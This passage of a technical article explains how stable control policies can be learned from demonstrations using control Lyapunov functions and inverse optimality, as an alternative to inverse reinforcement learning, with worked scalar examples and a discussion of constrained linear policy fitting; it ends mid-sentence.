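# Learning stability-certified policies from demonstrations as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning

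## Demonstrations, inferred costs and stability certificates

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, an expert performs a task, sensors record it, and an algorithm computes a controller for a machine from the recordings. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. One large branch, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses the recordings to infer what the expert wanted. It looks for a cost that the expert's behaviour keeps low, then computes a controller that keeps the same cost low. Another line of work looks for a certificate, a function whose checkable properties prove that the controller brings the machine to its goal.

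Take a person who holds a robot arm by the wrist and guides it to a cup, several times over, from different starting positions. The *state* x of the arm is the list of numbers that, together with the motor commands, fixes what happens next: the joint angles and joint velocities. The *input* u is whatever a controller may choose at each moment, in this case the motor torques. The physical arm is the *plant*. Its motion obeys an equation of the form

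dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) describes how the state changes with the motors off, under gravity and momentum, and g(x) describes how strongly each torque pushes on each part of the state. Engineers call such a system *control-affine*, because the input enters linearly. Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard equations of mechanics have this form. They also assume that the learner knows f and g, and much of what follows depends on that.

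A *policy*, also called a controller or control law, is a rule u = π(x) that gives an input for every state. The plant is called the *closed loop* when a policy acts on it and the *open loop* when it is alone. A policy works better than a fixed list of commands when something disturbs the machine. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), wind blows a robot off its route. The fixed list then leads the robot past the goal, but the policy still gives an action for the robot's new square.

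A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of states, sometimes with the inputs. One can try to use a set of demonstrations to learn the policy, the cost it is assumed to minimize, or a stability certificate from which a policy can be derived.

### Copying the policy

Behaviour cloning learns a policy directly from the demonstrations. The engineer takes pairs of state and input from the recordings and fits a parametric function, such as a neural network, usually by least squares, to predict the input from the state. This is supervised learning, and it requires no model of the plant or theory of the expert's behaviour.

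When the cloned policy runs, a small error in the control input moves the arm slightly off the recorded paths. The policy has less data there, so it errs more and moves the arm further off. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of this compounding error back to Dean Pomerleau's 1988 work. A well-known remedy, the DAgger algorithm, has the expert label the states the learner reached and retrains the policy on them, but this requires the expert to stay available.

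Without such help, imitation can fail badly even in a setting that looks harmless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied plants in which disturbances die out exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control, and experts whose policies are smooth and deterministic. They proved that for some such problems, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error in execution that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, the factor grows at most polynomially.

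Their proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other, and the data are too few for the learner to identify its plant. A policy that imitates well on the recorded states therefore destabilises one of the two. In their simulation of a hard case, sending no input did better than every learned policy, because the plant settles by itself.

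Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that randomise in a way that depends strongly on the state, can avoid the bound. Plain cloning can too, if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the state space. The assumption most relevant to certificates is that the learner does not know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that when f and g are known, some procedures avoid the blow-up, though they may require a lot of computation.

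### Inferring the cost

IRL assumes that an expert's actions follow from something simpler, such as the expert's preferences. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a driver crossing a city in a hurry. A policy that copies the driver learns to turn right at a certain junction, but it has no guidance at a junction the driver never visited. A learner that infers the driver's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere.

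Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and control engineers mostly speak of costs. For the arm, one might suppose that the cost per second is a weighted sum of squared distance to the cup, squared torque and closeness to the table's edge, with unknown weights. Most algorithms then run a loop:

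1. Guess the weights.
2. Solve the control problem: find the policy that minimises the total of this cost over time.
3. Run that policy, in simulation or on the plant, and compare its trajectories with the demonstrations.
4. Change the weights so that the demonstrations look cheaper than what the policy did, and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the loop a form that many later methods build on. They total each term of the reward separately along the trajectories of each policy and of the expert. They then choose the weights under which the expert outperforms all policies tried so far by the widest margin. The loop stops when this margin drops below a tolerance ε. If the learner's totals lie within ε of the expert's, the two perform within ε of each other under any weights of length at most 1, including the true ones,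 so the learner can do well without having found the true weights. However, this bounds only accumulated reward, and a policy can come close to the expert's total over a finite or discounted run and still fail to settle at the target.

IRL has had two difficulties since the beginning. The first is that step 2 requires solving a full optimal control problem on every iteration. This takes a lot of computation for nonlinear plants, and Tesfazgi and colleagues observe that some leading methods solve the problem only approximately, giving up precision for speed. The second is that many costs fit the same data. For example, multiplying a cost by ten does not change the best policy, and a cost of zero makes every policy optimal. Researchers add a further criterion to choose among the candidates, such as the maximum margin or the maximum-entropy distribution over behaviours, but the set of candidates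 stays large.

According to Tesfazgi and colleagues, proofs that the loop's final policy converges to the target typically exist only for linear plants with quadratic costs, or where an engineer has designed the stable solution by hand.

### What the inner problem involves

Suppose the cost per unit time is q(x) + uᵀRu. Here q(x) penalises being away from the target, and uᵀRu penalises effort; with a single input it is just a positive number times u². The *value function* V(x) is the lowest total cost still to be paid from state x onwards. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation:

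min over u of [ q(x) + uᵀRu + ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ] = 0

The first two terms are the rate at which the controller incurs cost. In the last term, ∇V(x) is the gradient of V, the direction in which the remaining cost rises fastest, and f(x) + g(x)u is the velocity of the state, so their product is the rate at which the remaining cost changes. Under the best input the sum is zero, because the remaining cost falls as fast as the controller incurs cost. Under any other input the sum is zero or more, so the remaining cost falls no faster than the controller incurs cost.

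Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the optimal policy in terms of V:

π(x) = −½ R⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

The value function therefore determines the policy without further optimisation, but it is hard to compute. The HJB equation is a nonlinear partial differential equation over the whole state space, and the computation needed to solve it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The equation also assumes that V is differentiable, but some control problems have no differentiable V, as Tedrake (2009) warns in notes for an MIT course.

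### Stability and how to certify it

An *equilibrium* of the closed loop is a state x where f(x) + g(x)π(x) = 0, so the system stays there once it reaches it. We can shift the coordinates to put the target at x = 0, and the aim is to make that point an equilibrium to which the arm returns.

*Asymptotic stability* makes this precise with two requirements. First, for every distance d > 0 there must be a distance δ > 0 such that a trajectory starting within δ of the target never moves further than d from it. Second, trajectories must converge to the target. Convergence alone would allow an arm to start a millimetre from the cup, swing across the room and then come back, which the first requirement rules out. Stability is *global* if trajectories converge from every state and *local* if they converge only from states in some neighbourhood of the target.

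Checking this by following every trajectory is hopeless. Lyapunov's method replaces the trajectories with a single function V, which behaves like an energy. It has to satisfy

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;
- ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) < 0 for every x other than 0.

The second line is the rate of change of V along the motion, and one can compute it at each state without solving the equations of motion. If V always falls and has its only minimum at the target, the state must converge to the target. Such a V is called a *Lyapunov function*, and its existence proves asymptotic stability. For a global result, V must also grow without bound as x moves away from the target. If the second condition holds only in some region, then a trajectory that starts in any bounded set {V(x) ≤ c} inside that region stays in the set and converges to the target.

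A Lyapunov function belongs to a given policy. Before there is a policy, the corresponding object is the *control Lyapunov function* (CLF): a smooth V, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, for which at every other state *some* input makes V fall. In the form used by Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*,

inf over u of ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) < 0 for every x other than 0.

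For control-affine systems, this condition needs checking only at states where ∇V(x)·g(x) = 0. There the input cannot affect how V changes, so the drift alone must decrease V, which requires ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0. At every other state, a large enough input in the right direction decreases V, assuming the motors can supply it. Given a CLF, choosing an input that decreases V at each state gives a policy, and a formula by Eduardo Sontag computes such an input directly from V, f and g.

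The smallest example that shows all this is the plant dx/dt = x + u, with one state and one input. Left alone, it obeys dx/dt = x and runs away from 0 exponentially. Try V = x². Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x(x + u) = 2x² + 2xu

and at any x other than 0 one can make this negative, for instance with u = −2x, which gives −2x². So V = x² is a CLF, and a global one. Now take the policies u = −kx. The closed loop is dx/dt = (1 − k)x, and dV/dt = 2(1 − k)x², which is negative exactly when k exceeds 1. At k = 1 the state stays wherever it happens to be, and below 1 it diverges.

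This toy example also shows how a certificate could help a learner. Suppose the expert uses k = 1.05, and a clone fitted to slightly noisy recordings ends up with k = 0.98. The clone's inputs are within seven per cent of the expert's on every recorded state, but the expert's state shrinks to zero while the clone's grows without limit. A learner that is given the plant model and required to make x² fall cannot return 0.98. This protection depends on the model's accuracy. If the real plant is dx/dt = 1.1x + u, then k = 1.05 passes the check on the assumed model, but the real state still grows.

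### Why a certificate might stand in for a cost

Nothing so far connects certificates with costs. The link comes from reading the HJB equation again with the optimal policy put in. The minimum is then attained, and moving two terms across gives

∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) = −q(x) − π(x)ᵀRπ(x)

The left side is the rate of change of V in the closed loop, and the right side is negative wherever q(x) is positive. So the value function falls along every trajectory of the optimal policy, at a rate equal to the running cost. If V is also zero at the target, positive elsewhere and smooth, it meets Lyapunov's conditions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is a CLF. *Global Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2014) gives the global version, and *Optimal Control with Lyapunov Stability Guarantees for Space Applications* (2025) uses the same fact to stabilise spacecraft.

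For dx/dt = x + u with cost x² + u², substituting V = px² into the HJB equation gives 1 + 2p − p² = 0, whose positive solution is p = 1 + √2. The optimal policy is u = −px, or about −2.41x, so its gain is well above the stability threshold of 1.

Optimality does not by itself ensure stability. If the cost for the same plant is u² alone, with no penalty on x, the optimal control is zero and the state diverges. V is then zero everywhere, so it cannot certify stability. Tesfazgi and colleagues therefore consider only what they call a *meaningful cost*, which is positive everywhere except at the target and penalises control effort.

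The other way is discounting, common in reinforcement learning, which gives later costs less weight. With discount rate ρ, the value function V changes at the rate ρV minus the running cost, so it can rise. In the example with cost x² + u², setting ρ = 3 lowers the optimal gain to about 0.62. The state then diverges under the optimal policy, even though the cost is meaningful, because most of the cost comes late and is heavily discounted. The optimal policy stabilizes this example only when ρ is below 2. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) states that, for noisy systems, it is sufficient for stability that the running cost exceeds, up to a constant, the value function times a number larger than the discount rate. In practice people mostly discount lightly, so this failure is infrequent, but the condition is worth checking.

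With those exceptions, an optimal value function is itself a certificate, which suggests a shortcut for learning a policy from demonstrations. IRL infers a cost and then requires solving for its value function, which must satisfy an equation at every state. One could instead search directly among CLFs, which have to satisfy only an inequality, choose the one whose policy best reproduces the demonstrations, and compute that policy from a formula. This removes the inner control problem, and the chosen CLF proves convergence under the policy. In *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) makes a similar case for Lyapunov methods in general, arguing that a controller guaranteed to do the task is often enough, even if it isn't optimal.

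A control Lyapunov function (CLF) learned from demonstrations is enough for an engineer who only wants the arm to reach the cup. Someone who wants to know what the demonstrator was minimising can use the CLF in place of an inferred cost only if it is also the value function of some meaningful cost.

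## Which stabilising policies are optimal for some cost

Inverse optimality reverses the usual order of optimal control by starting with a policy or a CLF that already works and looking for a cost that it minimises. If every stabilising policy had such a cost, learning a stable policy and inferring a cost would be the same problem. This is nearly true, but for the usual kind of cost, an optimal policy must push against the plant's drift at least twice as hard as stability alone requires.

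### Kalman's test for linear policies

Rudolf Kalman posed this question for linear plants in his 1964 paper "When is a linear control system optimal?". *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) traces the inverse problem of optimal control back to Kalman. The plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu with a single input, and the policy is u = −Kx. The candidate costs are quadratic, xᵀQx + ru², where r is positive and xᵀQx is never negative.

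For the plant dx/dt = x + u one can find the answer by hand, as before but with general weights. With the cost qx² + ru² and V = px², the optimal gain is k = p/r, and the HJB equation becomes

q + 2p − p²/r = 0

and replacing p by rk gives

q = rk(k − 2)

Every gain above 1 stabilises this plant, but q is non-negative only if k is at least 2. An expert with gain 1.5 brings the state to zero from any starting point. Up to scale, the formula gives this expert the cost −0.75x² + u², whose negative term rewards distance from the target.

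The gain 1.5 is not optimal for any cost that penalises squared distance and squared effort and nothing else, because a gain of 3 uses the same total effort and converges faster. Starting from x₀, the policy u = −kx uses a total squared effort of k²x₀²/(2(k − 1)) and accumulates a total squared distance of x₀²/(2(k − 1)). With k = 1.5, the effort is 2.25x₀² and the distance is x₀². With k = 3, the effort is again 2.25x₀², but the distance is only 0.25x₀².

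The gain 2 is the borderline case, with q = 0. Doing nothing would use less effort, but among policies that bring the state to zero, u = −2x uses the least. This is because u² equals (u + 2x)² minus the rate of change of 2x², so the total effort over a run that ends at zero is 2x₀² plus the integral of (u + 2x)², which is smallest when u = −2x. Gains between 1 and 2 use more effort than u = −2x and bring the state to zero more slowly.

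Kalman's general answer avoids the search for Q. If the plant is controllable, a stabilising K is optimal for some cost of this kind exactly when

|1 + K(jωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω

where j is the square root of −1. Suppose a sine wave of frequency ω enters the loop at the input. The term K(jωI − A)⁻¹B describes what the plant and the policy send back round to the input, and engineers call the whole expression inside the bars the *return difference*. Its reciprocal compares the effect of a disturbance with feedback to the effect without it, so the inequality means that optimal feedback never amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. For the scalar plant,

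|1 + k/(jω − 1)|² = (ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1)

This is at least 1 when (k − 1)² is at least 1. For a stabilising gain, this again means k ≥ 2. With k = 1.5, the return difference at zero frequency is 0.5, so the feedback doubles the effect of a slow disturbance. The test involves only the plant and K, so later algorithms could impose it directly on a policy fitted to data.

Raising the gain does not always make a stabilising policy optimal for some cost. Take a cart with unit mass and some friction, whose position y and velocity v obey dy/dt = v and dv/dt = −v + u. The policy u = −κy acts like a spring attached to the target, and for any κ > 0 the friction eventually brings the cart to rest there. For this policy, Kalman's inequality reduces to κ ≥ 2ω², which fails at high enough frequencies ω whatever κ is.

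An optimal input is a negative multiple of ∂V/∂v, the rate at which the remaining cost V rises with velocity. The spring applies no force when y = 0, however fast the cart is moving. If the spring were optimal, V would therefore be constant along the whole line y = 0, and so zero there. This would mean that a cart passing through the target at any speed had no remaining cost, whereas a policy that minimises a cost on position, velocity and effort would brake the cart there.

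### A policy in closed form from a CLF

Nonlinear plants have no frequency test, and the theory uses the CLF instead. In 1983 Zvi Artstein proved that if a control-affine plant has a smooth CLF, it also has a stabilising policy that is smooth everywhere except possibly at the target. His proof patches together local choices of the input, which doesn't give an engineer anything to program. Sontag's *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization* (1989) replaced the patching with a formula for the policy.

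Two quantities are needed, and they recur in everything that follows:

a(x) = ∇V(x)ᵀf(x)

b(x) = ∇V(x)ᵀg(x)R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

Here a is the rate at which V changes with the motors off, and b measures how much leverage the input has over V. The leverage is never negative. In these terms V is a CLF if a < 0 at every state other than the target where b = 0. With R set to the identity matrix, Sontag's formula is

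u = −[(a + √(a² + b²))/b] gᵀ∇V where b > 0, and u = 0 where b = 0

Substituting this input gives dV/dt = −√(a² + b²), which is negative everywhere except at the target. Dividing by b causes no trouble away from the target, because as b shrinks towards zero at a state where a is negative, the numerator shrinks faster.

Sontag found the formula by fixing the state x and treating a and gᵀ∇V as the coefficients of an imaginary linear plant with a single state. The CLF condition then means that some input can stabilise this plant. Solving a linear-quadratic control problem for the plant at every x, which only requires solving a quadratic equation, gives the formula. The weight on the plant's state is a free choice, and Sontag set it equal to b. This penalises effort more heavily relative to the state where the input has little effect on V, and so keeps the input small there.

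The policy is continuous at the target if V has what Sontag calls the *small control property*, meaning that close enough to the target, arbitrarily small inputs suffice to make V fall. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018) point out in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* that without this property the input can jump at the target, though the policy still stabilises the plant. They also cite extensions of the formula to inputs confined to a ball or a polytope. Real motors need such extensions because the original formula assumes that any input is available.

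For dx/dt = x + u and V = x², a is 2x² and b is 4x², and the formula gives u = −(1 + √5)x, a gain of about 3.24. Using V = ½x² instead, as Sontag does for one-dimensional plants, changes only the units of the certificate, but the gain drops to 1 + √2, about 2.41. It is not a coincidence that both gains are above 2. The dependence on units is a problem, though, if V comes from data that determine only its shape.

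### The gap between stable and optimal

Sontag's policy is one member of a family. Consider any policy of the form

u = −λ(x)R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

with a positive factor λ that may vary with the state. Under it V changes at the rate a − λb, so V certifies stability if

λb > a

away from the target. When is V also the value function? The optimal policy for an effort weight R̂ is −½R̂⁻¹gᵀ∇V, and this equals the given policy if R̂ = R/(2λ). With the effort weight settled, the HJB equation leaves only one possible state cost:

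q̂(x) = λb/2 − a

It is positive exactly when

λb > 2a

Where the drift already lowers V, a is negative and both conditions hold for any positive λ. Where the drift raises V, a stabilising policy's control has to lower V faster than the drift raises it, and an optimal policy's control has to lower it more than twice as fast. For the scalar plant with V = x² and R = 1, λ is k/2, so the policy is stabilising when k > 1 and optimal when k > 2.

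Choosing a different V would not fix the failure of k = 1.5. If the effort weight is any positive function r(x), the same calculation gives q̂(x) = r(x)k(k − 2)x², which is negative for k = 1.5 at every x other than 0.

Krstić and Tsiotras (1999), in *Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a Rigid Spacecraft*, state the result as a design rule. If the policy u = −R⁻¹gᵀ∇V makes V fall everywhere except at the target, then the same policy multiplied by any β ≥ 2 is optimal for a meaningful cost with effort term uᵀRu. At β = 2 the state cost is 4(b − a), which is four times the rate at which V falls under the original policy and is therefore positive everywhere except at the target. For example, in the system ẋ = x + u, doubling the policy u = −1.5x gives u = −3x, which is optimal for the cost 3x² + u².

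Krstić and Tsiotras used the rule to turn a spinning spacecraft to a chosen orientation and bring it to rest. They constructed V by backstepping, which first treats the rate of spin as if it were the input and then designs the torque that produces this rate. In simulation the spacecraft started almost upside down and settled smoothly, and the design didn't require solving an HJB equation. However, the designer can't choose the cost. Krstić and Tsiotras acknowledge that it depends on the dynamics of the plant, and in their example the spacecraft's moments of inertia appear in both the state cost and the effort weight. The cost depends on the dynamics in general, because q̂ contains a, and a contains f.

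The factor of two also provides a safety margin. If a policy satisfies λb > 2a, V still falls when the policy's input is halved, so the plant converges even if the motors deliver only half of what the policy commands. An expert with gain 1.5 on the scalar plant has a smaller margin, because the plant no longer converges if the motors deliver two thirds or less of the commanded input.

A policy that cancels the plant's nonlinear terms can lose the margin in part of the state space. For dx/dt = x² + u, the policy u = −x² − x gives the closed loop dx/dt = −x. Halving the input changes this to dx/dt = ½x² − ½x, which diverges to infinity from any x above 1. The policy also pushes the state away from the target when x is below −1, where the drift alone would move it closer. The optimal policy for the cost x² + u² here is −x² − x√(x² + 1). It more than cancels the drift for positive x, where the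 drift is destabilising, but its input never exceeds ½ for negative x, where the drift already moves the state toward the target.

### In what sense every CLF is a value function

Sontag's formula always meets the stricter condition. It sets λb = a + √(a² + b²), and the square root is larger than |a| wherever b is positive, so λb exceeds 2a. Every CLF therefore has at least one policy that makes it the value function of a meaningful cost.

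Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović established this link in 1996 in the more demanding setting of robust stabilisation, where disturbances act on the plant and both the disturbances and the inputs are limited. A *robust* CLF is a function that the controller can make decrease under any disturbance within the limits, and the optimal control problem becomes a game in which the disturbance acts to raise the cost. According to *Generating a robustly stabilizable class of nonlinear systems for a converse optimality* (2021), they showed that every robust CLF solves the equation for the value of some meaningful game. They also gave a way to compute the optimal policy from the robust CLF without solving that equation. When there is no disturbance, their result reduces to the claim about ordinary CLFs and costs.

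People often shorten the result to "every CLF is a value function", but this leaves out two conditions. The first is that the effort weight must be free to vary. For example, if the plant is dx/dt = x + u and the effort cost is ru², then V = x² is the value function only when the state cost is x²/r − 2x², which is positive only if r < ½. Setting r = 1 makes it negative, so V = x² is a CLF for this plant but not the value function of any cost q(x) + u² with q non-negative. For the plant dx/dt = x³ + u and the same V, no constant r works, because the state cost x²/r − 2x⁴ becomes negative far from the target, so the weight has to shrink as the state grows.

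Tesfazgi and colleagues argue that a search limited to Lyapunov functions loses nothing, because every CLF is the value function of a cost with a constant matrix R. The x³ example shows that this is too strong. The theorem they go on to prove lets the effort weight vary with the state, as it should, and has the state cost λb/2 − a. (Their HJB equation fits an effort term of ½uᵀRu and not the uᵀRu they write down, so their effort weight is twice the R/(2λ) derived above.)

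The other condition is on the policy. The result guarantees a cost for each CLF when it is paired with a suitable policy, but not for every policy that the CLF certifies. For example, V = x² proves convergence for gains of both 1.5 and 3, but of the two, only 3 is optimal for a cost of the form q(x) + r(x)u².

Suppose the demonstrations come from the expert with gain 1.5. An IRL algorithm that looks for costs qx² + ru² with q ≥ 0 can't reproduce this gain, and the closest it can reach is 2. A learner that computes its policy from Sontag's formula can't reproduce it either, because the formula only yields gains above 2. A learner that requires only λb > a can return 1.5. This may be one reason why Tesfazgi and colleagues let the engineer choose λ when they infer a CLF from recordings.

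### When the CLF gives back the original optimum

So far the cost has been whatever the algebra produced. Suppose instead that an engineer has a particular cost in mind, q(x) + uᵀRu, and a CLF, but can't solve the HJB equation. Freeman and Primbs (1996), in *Control Lyapunov functions*, analysed a policy for this situation. It is Sontag's policy with the engineer's state cost put under the square root, so that the factor becomes

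λ(x) = (a + √(a² + qb))/b

The input is again zero where b = 0. They showed that this method recovers the linear-quadratic optimum on linear plants. More generally, it recovers the optimal policy whenever the CLF's level sets have the same shape as the value function's.

A *level set* is the set of states where a function takes a given value, like a contour line on a map. If V and the true value function V* have the same level sets, the gradient of V is a positive multiple of the gradient of V* at every state.

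1. Multiply ∇V by a positive number c at some state. Then a grows by the factor c and b by c², so λ falls by the factor c and the product λ∇V stays the same. The policy depends only on the direction of the gradient, so using V in the formula gives the same input as using V*.
2. Put V* itself into the formula. The HJB equation says that a = b/4 − q, hence a² + qb = (b/4 + q)², and λ comes out as exactly ½. The policy is then −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇V*, which is the optimal one.

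The first step also removes the problem with units in Sontag's original formula. In one dimension, all gradients that point away from the target have the same direction at any given point. So for dx/dt = x + u with cost x² + u², the Lyapunov functions x², ½x² and x⁴ all give the optimal gain 1 + √2.

With two or more state variables, the contours of the CLF can differ from those of the value function. In a doctoral thesis, Primbs (1999) treats the CLF as an approximation to the value function and warns that policies of this kind rely heavily on the shape of its contours and can perform poorly when that shape is wrong. Primbs also shows that Sontag's formula belongs to the class of *pointwise min-norm* policies, which Freeman and Kokotović had studied. At each state, such a policy picks the smallest input that makes V fall at a prescribed rate. It does not look ahead, so any information it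 uses about the future must come from the shape of V.

A hand moving in a plane shows how much this can raise the total cost. Let the input be the hand's velocity, so that dx/dt = u, and let the cost be |x|² + |u|². With no drift, the policy of Freeman and Primbs moves the hand down the gradient of V at speed |x|. If V = x₁² + x₂², the contours are circles, the hand goes straight to the target, and the total cost from the point (1, 1) is 2, the minimum. If V = x₁² + cx₂² with a large c, the contours are long, thin ellipses, so the hand first drops almost vertically to the x₁ axis and then follows the axis to the target. As c grows, the total cost approaches 3.30, about 65 per cent above the optimum. V decreases all the way to the target in both cases, so both certificates are equally valid.

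By inverse optimality, even the detour is optimal for something. The quadratic equation that defines λ can be rearranged to show that the policy minimises the total of

(q(x) + uᵀRu)/(2λ(x))

This is the engineer's own cost multiplied by a weight that depends on the state. For the hand, the weight is large wherever x₂ is not close to zero, which is why it is optimal to drive x₂ to zero first. Tesfazgi and colleagues likewise interpret their policy as minimising the original running cost divided by λ, and they conclude that the approximation preserves the balance between state cost and effort. They state this for CLFs whose contours match those of the value function, but the algebra holds for any CLF.

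That is less reassuring than it may seem, because the comparison between states can be badly distorted even though the ratio of state cost to effort is unchanged at each state. The hand's detour comes entirely from that distortion.

### Costs that tie the input to the state

Every cost up to this point has been a sum of a term for the state and a term for the effort. Without that restriction, the expert with gain 1.5 becomes optimal after all. The cost is

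1.25x² + 2xu + u²

With V = ½x², the bracket in the HJB equation is 2.25x² + 3xu + u² = (u + 1.5x)², which reaches its minimum of zero at u = −1.5x. The cost equals (x + u)² + 0.25x², so it is positive unless x and u are both zero.

The term x + u is dx/dt, so this expert is minimising speed and distance rather than effort as such, which is a reasonable goal for someone guiding a machine. Every stabilising gain k on this plant is optimal for a cost of this form, (dx/dt)² + (k − 1)²x². Whether gain 1.5 counts as irrational therefore depends on whether the analyst includes speed in the cost.

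The same trick works far more widely. Let π be any stabilising policy with a Lyapunov function V, and define the running cost as

(u − π(x))ᵀR(x)(u − π(x)) − ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u)

The last term is the rate at which V falls, so over any run that ends at the target it adds up to the starting value V(x₀). The choice of input therefore affects only the total of the first term, which is zero when u = π(x), so π is optimal among all inputs that bring the state to the target. If R(x) is large enough at each state, the running cost is positive everywhere away from the target. For the gain 1.5 with V = ½x² and R = 1, this construction gives 1.25x² + 2xu + u² again. It also gives a cost for the cart on its spring.

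Allowing terms that mix x and u therefore makes every stabilising policy with a smooth Lyapunov function optimal. But the cost then contains the policy itself, and calling π optimal for a penalty on deviating from π adds very little to calling it stable. Optimality also no longer guarantees the safety margin, since halving the gain from 1.5 to 0.75 lets the state diverge. Costs with separate terms for state and effort exclude some stable behaviour, so optimality for such a cost is a stronger property than stability.

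### Many costs for one policy

Where a suitable cost exists, it is never the only one. On dx/dt = x + u, the policy u = −3x is optimal for

- 3x² + u², with value function V = 3x²;
- 2x⁴ + (2/3)x²u², with value function V = x⁴.

The HJB equation confirms the second: 2x⁴ + 4x⁴ − 6x⁴ = 0. The two costs imply different views about how bad it is to be far away. Starting from x = 2 is four times as costly as starting from x = 1 under 3x² + u², and sixteen times as costly under the other. Yet the policies are identical at every state, so no recording on this plant, however long or precise, could tell them apart. (One might object that the second cost makes effort free at x = 0. The cost (1 + x²)(3x² + u²) doesn't, and it has the same optimal policy.)

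Both are cases of a general construction. Let V be the value function for a running cost q + uᵀRu, and relabel its contours by an increasing function φ with φ(0) = 0. Multiplying the HJB equation for V by φ′(V) gives the HJB equation for the running cost φ′(V)(q + uᵀRu), with value function φ(V) and the same minimising input. In the example, φ(V) = V²/9, which turns 3x² into x⁴. Every such φ gives a cost with the same optimal policy, so these costs include far more than constant multiples of the original.

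When a plant has more state variables than inputs, relabelling is not the only source of ambiguity. The policy depends on the value function only through gᵀ∇V, the part of the gradient that the input can act on. Suppose the cart's policy is optimal for a quadratic cost that penalises both position y and velocity v. Adding a small multiple εy² to the value function leaves ∂V/∂v unchanged, so the policy and the effort weight do not change. Only the state cost changes, by −2εyv, and it remains positive for small enough ε. The cost is therefore ambiguous even among quadratic costs with a fixed effort weight.

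A narrow choice of candidate costs can hide this ambiguity from IRL users. If the candidates are qx² + ru², for instance, a gain of 3 implies q/r = 3, and the answer looks unique. Pauwels and colleagues object that earlier methods search for the cost in overly restricted classes of functions. They also point out that most of the theory since Kalman starts from a complete control law, whereas experiments supply trajectories. The analysis above likewise assumes that the policy is known at every state, but recordings show it only along a few paths, and with noise.

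## Fitting linear policies with stability or optimality constraints

When both the plant and the policy are linear, a learner can impose stability or optimality while it fits the recordings. Most of the work on this uses discrete time, where the plant is

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t

with a random disturbance w_t, and the policy is u = Kx, now without a minus sign. The closed loop multiplies the state by A + BK at each step, so it is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A + BK has absolute value below 1. The learner knows A and B and has N pairs of state and input from an expert whose inputs are noisy. Behaviour cloning, or plain fitting, chooses K by least squares, usually with a small penalty on large K.

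Least squares makes no use of A or B, so the gain that best fits the data can fail to stabilize the system. For example, the plant x_{t+1} = 1.25x_t + u_t is stabilized by gains between −2.25 and −0.25, and the expert uses K = −0.5. If every recorded state has magnitude 1 and the noise in the input has standard deviation 0.5, the least-squares gain is unstable about 31 per cent of the time with one state-input pair, 16 per cent with four and 2 per cent with sixteen.

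More data therefore solve the problem. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) makes the same point about finite-dimensional linear systems in general, where a small cloning error guarantees stability if the recordings cover the state space well enough. (In its plasma model, an arbitrarily small error can still grow into a blow-up.) Constraints should matter most when pairs are scarce, and *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) reports this pattern for neural network policies on a linear plant, where the constraints reduced overfitting.

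### Requiring optimality for some quadratic cost

Palan, Barratt and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, require K to be optimal for some cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu. They name the constraint after Kalman, whose frequency test answers the same question for a single input. Their version works for any number of inputs. There must exist matrices P, Q and R such that

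- P = Q + AᵀP(A + BK)
- RK + BᵀP(A + BK) = 0
- P ⪰ 0, Q ⪰ 0 and R ⪰ I

Here M ⪰ 0 means xᵀMx is never negative. The two equations are the discrete-time counterparts of the HJB equation and the optimal policy derived from it. The value function is xᵀPx, up to a constant that comes from the disturbance. The condition R ⪰ I only fixes the scale.

If Q is positive definite, xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function for the undisturbed plant, as in continuous time, so the fit produces a policy, a cost and a stability certificate.

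The constraint as written does not guarantee stability, although Palan and colleagues treat it as if it does. Setting K, P and Q to zero satisfies every line of it on any plant, including an unstable one. With Q at zero, the cost again penalizes only effort. Requiring Q to exceed some small positive multiple of the identity makes the constraint guarantee stability.

On the example plant, the constraint allows K = 0 and the gains from −0.45 down to, but not including, −1.25. The non-zero gains multiply the state by a number between 0 and 0.8 at each step, so they correct it fairly quickly and never overshoot. Suppose noise pushes the least-squares estimate from the true −0.5 to −0.1. Requiring only stability moves the estimate to just below −0.25, where the state barely shrinks, while requiring optimality with positive Q moves it to about −0.45, close to the true gain. If Q did not have to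 be positive, the nearest allowed gain would be 0, and the state would diverge.

The equations contain products of P and K, and of R and K, which makes the fitting problem non-convex. But they are linear in P, Q and R when K is fixed, and linear in K when the other three are fixed. Palan and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeats three steps:

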